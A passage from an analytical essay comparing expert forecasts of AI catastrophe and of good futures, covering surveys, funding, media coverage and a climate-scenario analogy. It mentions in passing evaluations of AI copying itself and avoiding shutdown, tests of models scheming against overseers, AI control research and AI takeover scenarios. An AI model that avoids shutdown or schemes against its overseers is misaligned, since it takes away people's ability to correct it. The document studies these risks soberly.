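| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the next wave, experts mostly estimated the size of AI's benefits. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Rapid progress would also raise yearly growth in advanced economies from about 2% to 5% in 2050. These forecasts are amounts, while the table lists probabilities, so we mostly can't tell whether the experts consider good or bad outcomes more likely.

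Two of the answers allow a rough comparison. Given rapid progress, the median expert sees a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and also a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050. At that rate an economy doubles in a little over seven years. The probabilities are equal even though the growth has to happen in 2050, while the catastrophe can happen in any year this century. This is evidence against the idea that experts readily believe in disasters but can't take very good outcomes seriously. However, fast growth is only one part of a good future, and it is an easy part to define.

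The panel asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median member of the public gave it a 35% chance, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public's estimate was the lowest, even though people with less practice with probabilities might seem more likely to be carried away by a vivid disaster. The public was not more hopeful in general, since the Forecasting Research Institute found in the spring wave that only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters. People can evidently be gloomy about AI as a whole and still give a specific, easily described accident a lower probability than experts and superforecasters do.

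### Twenty-four risks that don't add up

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their field, they gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

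If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average is 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. With cost-effective precautions, five risks stay above 10% and none drops below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against combining these probabilities into one total, because they did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would occur, and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% probability, for example, adding them would give an impossible 180%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%.

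The study's categories also overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the categories together would count that disaster twice. The number of experts who rated each risk ranged from 34 to 163, so a total would also combine the opinions of different groups of people.

The Delphi study's figures are much higher than LEAP's estimate of 1% or less by 2030, probably mostly because the two define catastrophe differently. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths, while a financial loss with no deaths could qualify in the Delphi study. The Delphi participants were also specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

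They also note that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, which could push the security ratings up. Weapons and dangerous capabilities did rank near the top, but so did the concentration of power. Inequality and unemployment stayed at 11% even with precautions, so the panel did not overlook slow, undramatic harms.

Counting the outcomes that each survey covers shows how rarely experts get to say anything about a good future:

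| Survey | Bad outcomes only | Benefits | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| LEAP, June–July 2026 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

(The 14 are the three versions of the extinction question and 11 scenarios that respondents rated for concern. The LEAP rows count the main topics in each wave's published summary.) LEAP's three waves are balanced overall. Somebody who reads only the Delphi study will see 24 probabilities of harm and no probability of anything good, though a long list of dangers doesn't show that any single estimate is too high.

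### From 0.12% to 20%

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why informed people give such different estimates of the risk from AI. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

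Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

They also did not expect the next few years to resolve much of their disagreement. The organisers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

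Both groups thought that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing every human would be difficult even for a very advanced AI;
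- how well society would respond to the danger.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The groups were much closer on this question, with the concerned group giving a 40% probability and the sceptics 30%.

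If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly nineteen times their 0.12%. The longer period alone wouldn't explain that gap, so they must expect most of the bad outcomes to come late in the period or to fall short of existential catastrophe. The longer question changed both the period and the outcomes, and the medians don't show how much each change contributed.

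Ease of description probably doesn't explain a gap this large. The concerned group's probability was more than 160 times the sceptics', whereas splitting outcomes into parts moved estimates much less in experiments, for instance from 32% to 53% for unnatural deaths. Changes in wording and example odds did move college graduates' estimates by a factor of almost a million, but the concerned and sceptical groups were given the same wording. Ease of description could create the gap only if it influenced one group far more than the other, perhaps because the concerned participants had known detailed stories of AI catastrophe for years. But then their estimates should also have stayed far above the sceptics' on the thousand-year question, and they didn't. Both groups' numbers could still be too high, because comparing them wouldn't reveal a bias they share.

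*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, using language models to break the guests' arguments into separate premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values. Across all the topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. People who believed in catastrophe only because it makes a simple story would presumably need fewer premises. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue harder, so the count is weak evidence of who is right. But it does show that a briefly stated outcome can still need a long argument to support it.

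### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters normally improve by finding out how they did. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Somebody who believes the chance is *q* and announces *p* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The expected penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If the event is human extinction, however, nobody is left to apply the first penalty, and only (1 − *q*)*p*² remains. That is smallest at *p* = 0, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should answer 0%, even if they think extinction is likely. Bets have the same problem, because someone who bet on extinction couldn't collect their winnings.

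Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will kill at least 95% of humanity. The forecasting site's community estimates a 45% chance, with a range of 13% to 86%. The question is due to resolve in June 2101, so even if some people survive a catastrophe, they could wait decades to check the forecast.

The 2022 tournament avoided the delay by rewarding participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives them a reason to think carefully now, but it also rewards them for repeating a mistake that everyone shares. Most surveys don't reward accuracy at all, so nobody is under pressure to say 0%, but a careless answer earns as much as a careful one.

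After a good outcome, people would be around to score the forecasts, but they might not agree on the result. Suppose that in 2100 Americans live to 95 and hardly anybody has close friends. The phrase "extremely good" is too vague to determine whether the outcome to which the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance has happened. LEAP sometimes uses a vote to settle a question. For example, its question about artificial general intelligence asks whether more than half of the panel will agree that it exists.

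A forecast of how a panel will vote can be mistaken for the probability of an outcome. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one question asked what percentage of panelists would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", but the report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that a quarter of the panel will say "rapid" and the rest "moderate" should answer 25%, even though they think there is no chance that most of the panel will say "rapid".

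For some outcomes, people would disagree about the answer even if the question were precise. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about digital minds (computer systems that can have experiences), including whether the lives of such systems would be good or bad on balance. Few other surveys ask about both good and bad welfare. The answers leaned slightly positive, with no consensus. But the experts expected society to be divided over whether digital minds exist, so people may never agree on the facts needed to check these forecasts.

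### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is no reference class for the risk, as discussed earlier, and no theory from which anyone could calculate it, as astronomers can for asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for a government to impose burdens on people who don't share that judgement.

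A good record on other questions is little evidence of skill with very small probabilities. A forecaster who gives 1% to events that really have a one-in-a-million chance is ten thousand times too high, but the Brier score penalty is only about 0.0001 per question, compared with 0.25 for a 50% guess. This forecaster would look excellent in any normal tournament.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group of forecasters, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes if AI reached human level. Their median one-year forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. That is a good reason not to dismiss them as alarmists who misunderstand the technology, but predicting next year's test scores is a different task from predicting extinction.

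The 2023 survey also suggests that these forecasts are unreliable. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is presumably a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues concede that such effects count against the accuracy of their results. They reply that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that policymakers should combine it with other evidence, such as trends and economic models. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but if everyone overestimates outcomes that are easy to describe, the average will be too high as well.

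People who decline to give a probability still have to judge the risk when they make a decision. A government that rejects a safety rule, for example, is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. An estimate of 0.12% has no firmer foundation than one of 20%, and neither does a forecast that AI will make everyone rich.

How much the unreliability matters depends on how serious the policy's drawbacks are. Suppose a rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and its drawbacks are as bad as adding 0.01 percentage points to that risk. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%, so the sceptics and the concerned group should both support it. One of the sceptics similarly said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. If the drawbacks are a hundred times as bad, the rule is worth having only if the risk is above 10%.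 The two groups should then reach opposite decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully, because nobody can yet show whose estimate is closer to the truth.

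## Do catastrophic scenarios get more research and policy attention?

People could be giving AI catastrophe too much or too little attention, whatever its probability. One participant in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a study based on interviews from 2022, said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligent AI make the danger very easy to talk about, but that the easiest risk to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest.

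Whether catastrophic scenarios get more attention than good ones depends on what one counts. Philanthropists and researchers concerned with AI's long-run effects mostly try to prevent disasters, but businesses spend far more on making AI useful than those philanthropists spend on making it safe.

### Where the money goes

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of the year before. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which counts Coefficient's grants a little differently, gives these estimates:

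| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

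The total is about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders also give through one another. The table leaves out governments and AI companies' safety teams.

Some of these funders also pay for work on good outcomes directly. The OpenAI Foundation has a programme for curing diseases. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support healthcare technology and other positive uses of AI, though most of the fund's grants go to reducing existential risk. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of work on AI catastrophe, also spends heavily on global health and farm animals. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the organisation's total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion. About two thirds of that money went to causes other than AI catastrophe.

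Commercial spending is far larger. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, roughly 1,500 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. AI companies have grown very quickly since then, but even compared with 2024 investment, the grants expected for 2026 would amount to less than 1%.

People spend far more money pursuing AI's benefits than addressing its dangers, but they may well give less careful thought to which long-run future to aim for than to what could go wrong. William MacAskill argues that flourishing is neglected in this way. Investors pay for chips, data centres and products that they expect to make money, and hardly any of them need an opinion about what life should be like in 2100. A company can build an excellent medical AI without anyone asking whether longer lives would make people happier.

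### Leaving good futures to the companies

Some writers on catastrophe deliberately say little about good futures. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify scenarios in which AI could be involved in killing nearly everyone, according to who intended the killing: no one, a state, an institution, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself. They wrote the scenarios mainly for people who hear about extinction risk and ask "But how?" They devote little space to how wonderful AI could be because they expect AI companies' advertisements to cover that thoroughly.

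Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defends a similar division of labour. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about the benefits of AI, gives four reasons why he and Anthropic usually talk about risks instead:

- Market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, while people's actions can greatly change the risks. Amodei calls this maximising leverage.
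- A company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist.
- Amodei dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.
- Discussions of radical futures tend to sound like science fiction, with uploaded minds and space travel, which makes most people take them less seriously.

Of the four reasons, only leverage supports the view that work on risks does more good. A foundation changes little by funding a cancer drug that companies would develop anyway, but a test for dangerous AI behaviour might not be developed without its money. The other three reasons concern how optimism sounds, and they would discourage people from writing about good futures even if those futures badly needed study.

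The leverage argument is also stronger for some benefits than for others. Amodei hopes for progress on physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Companies can sell treatments for disease, but they have much less to gain from helping people who can't pay, or from working out what people would do all day if AI did their jobs. Market forces won't necessarily supply those benefits.

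The two defences also work badly together. Critch and Tsimerman leave it to the companies to describe good futures, but Amodei, who heads one of those companies, holds back from describing them for fear of sounding like an advertisement. If everybody followed both examples, most accounts of good futures would be advertisements, which rarely give probabilities or mention what could go wrong. Amodei seems aware of this problem, since he hopes that experts in biology, economics and international relations will write a better version of his essay.

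The essay's section on biology suggests what such work could look like, because it makes a claim about a rate that somebody could measure. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that more good researchers would have found such things sooner, and that AI could multiply the rate of discovery by ten or more, even though experiments on animals and people would still take time.

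### The companion essay on risks

In January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls it a sequel and says it was meant to jar people and provoke public debate.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei groups the dangers of AI into five kinds: AI systems that pursue their own goals, people who use AI for destruction, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change. This essay and his earlier, hopeful one start from the same imagined technology, millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The earlier essay describes a world where everything goes right, and the later one is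 explicitly not meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", so comparing them doesn't show which future is more probable. Amodei does think humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

The later essay also warns against stories that are too neat. Some pessimists argue that training an AI on many different tasks will inevitably teach it to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replies that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. He prefers the more modest argument that AI models already behave in many strange ways, that some strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that very capable models that behaved like that could threaten humanity. This argument doesn't depend on a particular story, so it is harder to dismiss as the product of one, but it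 also gives less reason to call catastrophe inevitable or even probable.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Comparing two kinds of catastrophe is a better test of what drives attention than comparing catastrophes with good futures, which differ in too many ways. An AI might seize control within days, or people might lose control gradually over decades. Either loss could be permanent, but the sudden one is much simpler to describe, so it should get more attention if ease of description drives attention.

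*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI does the work more cheaply, that second protection disappears. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Whoever controls the AI economy can use its wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to change course. For a while people might even grow richer, in which case the usual economic statistics wouldn't show that they were losing influence.

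In this account, no AI has to plot against anyone, and the catastrophe can't be dated to a single day. Even an outline of it takes a paragraph.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is a large, sudden event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, which weaken society until a modest shock makes it collapse permanently. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh expects this gradual process to end in a sudden event.

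Both works report the imbalance that the test predicts. Kulveit and colleagues write that deliberate misuse and abrupt action by AI systems have motivated most work on existential risk from AI. Kasirzadeh finds the same focus in the conventional discussion and quotes Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is by nature "a single decisive event". A slow decline would hardly count as one by that definition. But these researchers are all arguing for a neglected idea, so they have a reason to stress the neglect, and neither work includes a count of papers or grants.

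*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of the group Arb Research, does count papers and posts, and its numbers don't fit the simple prediction very well. These are some of its entries:

| Topic | Outputs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Attacking current models to find their weaknesses | 57 |
| Sparse coding, which looks for understandable concepts inside a model | 44 |
| Getting useful work safely out of AI that may be hostile | 22 |
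| Alignment of AI-assisted institutions, economies and cultures, among other things | 13 |
| Testing whether models scheme against their overseers | 7 |
| Testing whether models can copy themselves | 3 |

Scheming and self-copying are central to takeover scenarios, yet the tests for them have fewer outputs than the entry closest to gradual disempowerment. The most popular topics are ones that researchers can quickly test on existing models. Some of that work is also meant to prevent a takeover, so the table can't show the total attention the takeover scenario gets. The counts are also rough, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and left out policy and indirect risks, where much of the work on gradual disempowerment would belong. The reviewers acknowledge that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper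 about.

So researchers may prefer sudden catastrophes because they are easier to study, which is different from being easier to describe. For example, a laboratory can test whether a model lies, but not whether a country will slowly stop needing its citizens.

Urgency is another possible reason. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, partly because killing is more abrupt and so "arguably more time-sensitive to avert". Yet the first story they tell is a slow one that nobody intends. Robots gain legal rights, replace human workers and voters, and find solar panels more profitable than farmland, until most of the remaining people starve. (Even this slow story takes only a few years, from robots in ordinary homes in 2027 to the end of farming in the early 2030s.)

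The gradual scenarios have begun to attract criticism as well as interest. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) calls them a new class of scenario but considers them insufficiently worked out. He reads Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. as describing only feedback that makes matters worse, in societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Historically, people who lost jobs or power have tended to organise, and governments have responded or fallen. Such reactions could slow the decline, reverse it or turn it into something else.

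Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they answer that resistance may fail because people would already be losing the economic and political power they need to resist. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Jedlička's criticism is strong if people object while employers and governments still depend on them, but much weaker if they object only afterwards.

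This also suggests why the sudden version is easier to tell. If an AI takes over in a week, the writer can leave out strikes, elections and courts because there is no time for them. In a gradual version, the writer has to explain why all of them fail, which makes the story harder to write but doesn't by itself make the outcome less likely.

To separate ease of description from the other explanations, researchers could ask experts how likely and how preventable each kind of catastrophe is, then compare the answers with what those experts work on. If the experts judged both kinds equally likely and equally preventable but mostly studied sudden takeover, ease of description would be a much more plausible explanation.

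### The warnings of September 2026

The press is under more pressure than researchers to tell a simple story. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on Twitter that he had resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that the thread soon dominated headlines and cable news. One post, which claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had 24.1 million views within about two days.

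Other researchers then added warnings. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high". By 17 September, local television websites were covering the story (Brown, 2026, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

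The philosopher Carissa Véliz received dozens of press requests in a couple of days and thought the attention undeserved. *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) advises readers to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence they have and who gains if people believe it. Véliz suspects a sales pitch, and finds it ridiculous that a word from an executive whose company is about to go public can change the whole world's conversation. That suspicion doesn't fit this case well, because Coxon had just left the company and those who followed were mainly researchers, though employees can have a financial interest too. The question about evidence applies regardless of who is speaking.

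Some of the coverage loses detail by focusing on an endpoint that is easy to describe. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, although people could survive a loss of control.

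A forecast's time frame is also easy to lose when people repeat it. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributes its estimate to an Anthropic safety researcher and says it covers ten years. Véliz discusses a prediction of more than 10% by 2030. If that is the same estimate, the retelling more than doubled the annual risk, from about 1% for a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years to about 2.4% for the same chance spread between September 2026 and the end of 2030.

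We can't tell from this episode whether reporters covered the warnings because extinction is easy to describe, since a young insider who quits a famous company and accuses it of recklessness is news whatever the danger. A fairer test would compare this coverage with coverage of similar resignations over something harder to explain, such as the gradual loss of human influence.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

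Critics often argue that attention to the risk of extinction from AI distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

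The extinction headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. People rated how likely AI was to cause the harm "or be capable of causing" it, so the ratings mix perceived likelihood with perceived capability.

If the extinction headlines had distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These were the changes:

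| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the changes go the other way. The 0.42 drop in perceived impact looks like distraction, but it did not reappear in the third study. It also narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Only the 0.18 rise was clearly significant after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

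In the third study, participants also rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm or benefits. So the public doesn't automatically assume that the easiest outcome to describe is the most probable, even though a few headlines can make AI seem more capable of causing existential harm.

These were brief experiments with individuals, who could worry about two things at once without giving anything up. Institutions may face trade-offs that individuals don't, because a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about funding, expertise and regulation. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the wider evidence and found that attention to immediate harms had not fallen as talk of existential risk grew, and in some cases had risen.

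Extinction can be easy to describe, but making people more aware of it doesn't necessarily make them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public pressure. They think this is because people avoid thinking about their own death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, concern about AI rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

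### Safety laws and opportunity plans

Political attention has moved back and forth between AI safety and opportunity. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, France an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit a year later. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The European Commission announced a plan there to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*.

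Amodei saw this as a backlash that became inevitable after some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. In his view, opportunity rather than risk was driving many political decisions by 2025 and 2026, which he thought unfortunate because the real danger had grown in the meantime. He wrote this eight months before the September warnings, so it describes the mood of early 2026 and not a settled state of affairs.

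Political optimism can be as easy to describe as catastrophe. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction, wants a halt to advanced AI or strict international control. The investor Marc Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem and sees regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that the story in each manifesto narrows the choice of policies, but they study the manifestos' recommendations, not what governments later did.

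Andreessen's story is at least as simple as the one about extinction. "Growth" and "winning the race" avoid the usual difficulty of describing a good future because they don't specify what the growth is for. That makes them good slogans, and a government can act on them without deciding what a good life is.

Laws have to define catastrophe more precisely than slogans do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million, which is small compared with the investment plans. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that an AI model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition doesn't mention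 human extinction, and a court could check whether an incident met it. But because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, however bad it became.

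## Were bad outcomes over-forecast in climate, employment and economics?

We can compare some past warnings about climate change, automation and recessions with what happened, which we can't yet do for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

To simulate the future climate, modellers have to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Nobody knows, so they run a handful of scenarios. A set from around 2011 had four, called Representative Concentration Pathways. In the most extreme, RCP8.5, yearly emissions of carbon dioxide triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. (The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.)

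RCP8.5 was a baseline scenario, meaning it assumed no further effort to limit climate change. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, places it at about the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time and says that many with lower emissions were equally plausible. Yet many people came to present it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more.

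Hausfather and his co-authors partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The small number of pathways probably made things worse. *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science* (Heins) notes in a timeline that RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways within the baseline range when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its 2014 assessment. Anyone who wanted to show a world without climate policy therefore had only that pathway to use.

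The coal assumptions were also doubtful. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi traced them to "systematic errors in fossil production outlooks" (quoted in AEI's *The Battle for Climate Science and Policy Past and Why It Matters*). It was unclear whether people could ever dig up as much coal as RCP8.5 required. Modellers had relied on estimates of all the coal in the ground, a mistake unrelated to how easy it is to describe a hot planet.

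In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that people should stop treating the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. It was becoming less plausible every year because coal use had levelled off and clean energy was getting cheaper. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, calling it "neither problematic nor misleading". Chris Field, who had co-chaired part of the IPCC's 2014 assessment, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the "business-as-usual" description "remains 100% accurate", as Heins records.

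Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Climate Endgame* that RCP8.5 had matched total emissions up to then more closely than the other pathways, which was one argument in its favour. They accept that this may not last. Scenarios start from the same point and diverge later, so a good fit over fifteen years is weak evidence about 2100.

### What the new scenarios changed

In April 2026 Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment. They call the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model:

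| Highest scenario | First used in the IPCC assessment of | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI | 2001 | 4.6°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2013–14 | 4.9°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021–22 | 4.6°C |
| High | the next one | 3.3°C |

Donald Trump took the change as an admission that the old projections were wrong. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, answered that every round of modelling gets a new set of scenarios and that people had expected this one for years. That explains the timing of the new set, but not why its highest scenario is lower. Van Vuuren and colleagues lowered it because they no longer found the old one plausible.

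The new set has no "business as usual" scenario. Its medium scenario keeps 2025 policies unchanged and leads to 2.9°C of warming, but its designers say nobody should treat it as the most likely future. They give no probabilities and describe plausibility as a subjective judgement. Pielke's *Neither Desirable, nor Possible* quotes an older scenario report that had already called a single "business-as-usual" scenario "neither desirable nor possible".

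SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies do. Hausfather and colleagues attribute about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress, because they calculate about 3.5°C of warming in the average baseline scenario and about 2.8°C under current policies. They stress that nobody can know what would have happened without that progress. If they are roughly right, anyone who treated SSP5-8.5 as business as usual expected about one degree too much warming, even for a world that made no further effort.

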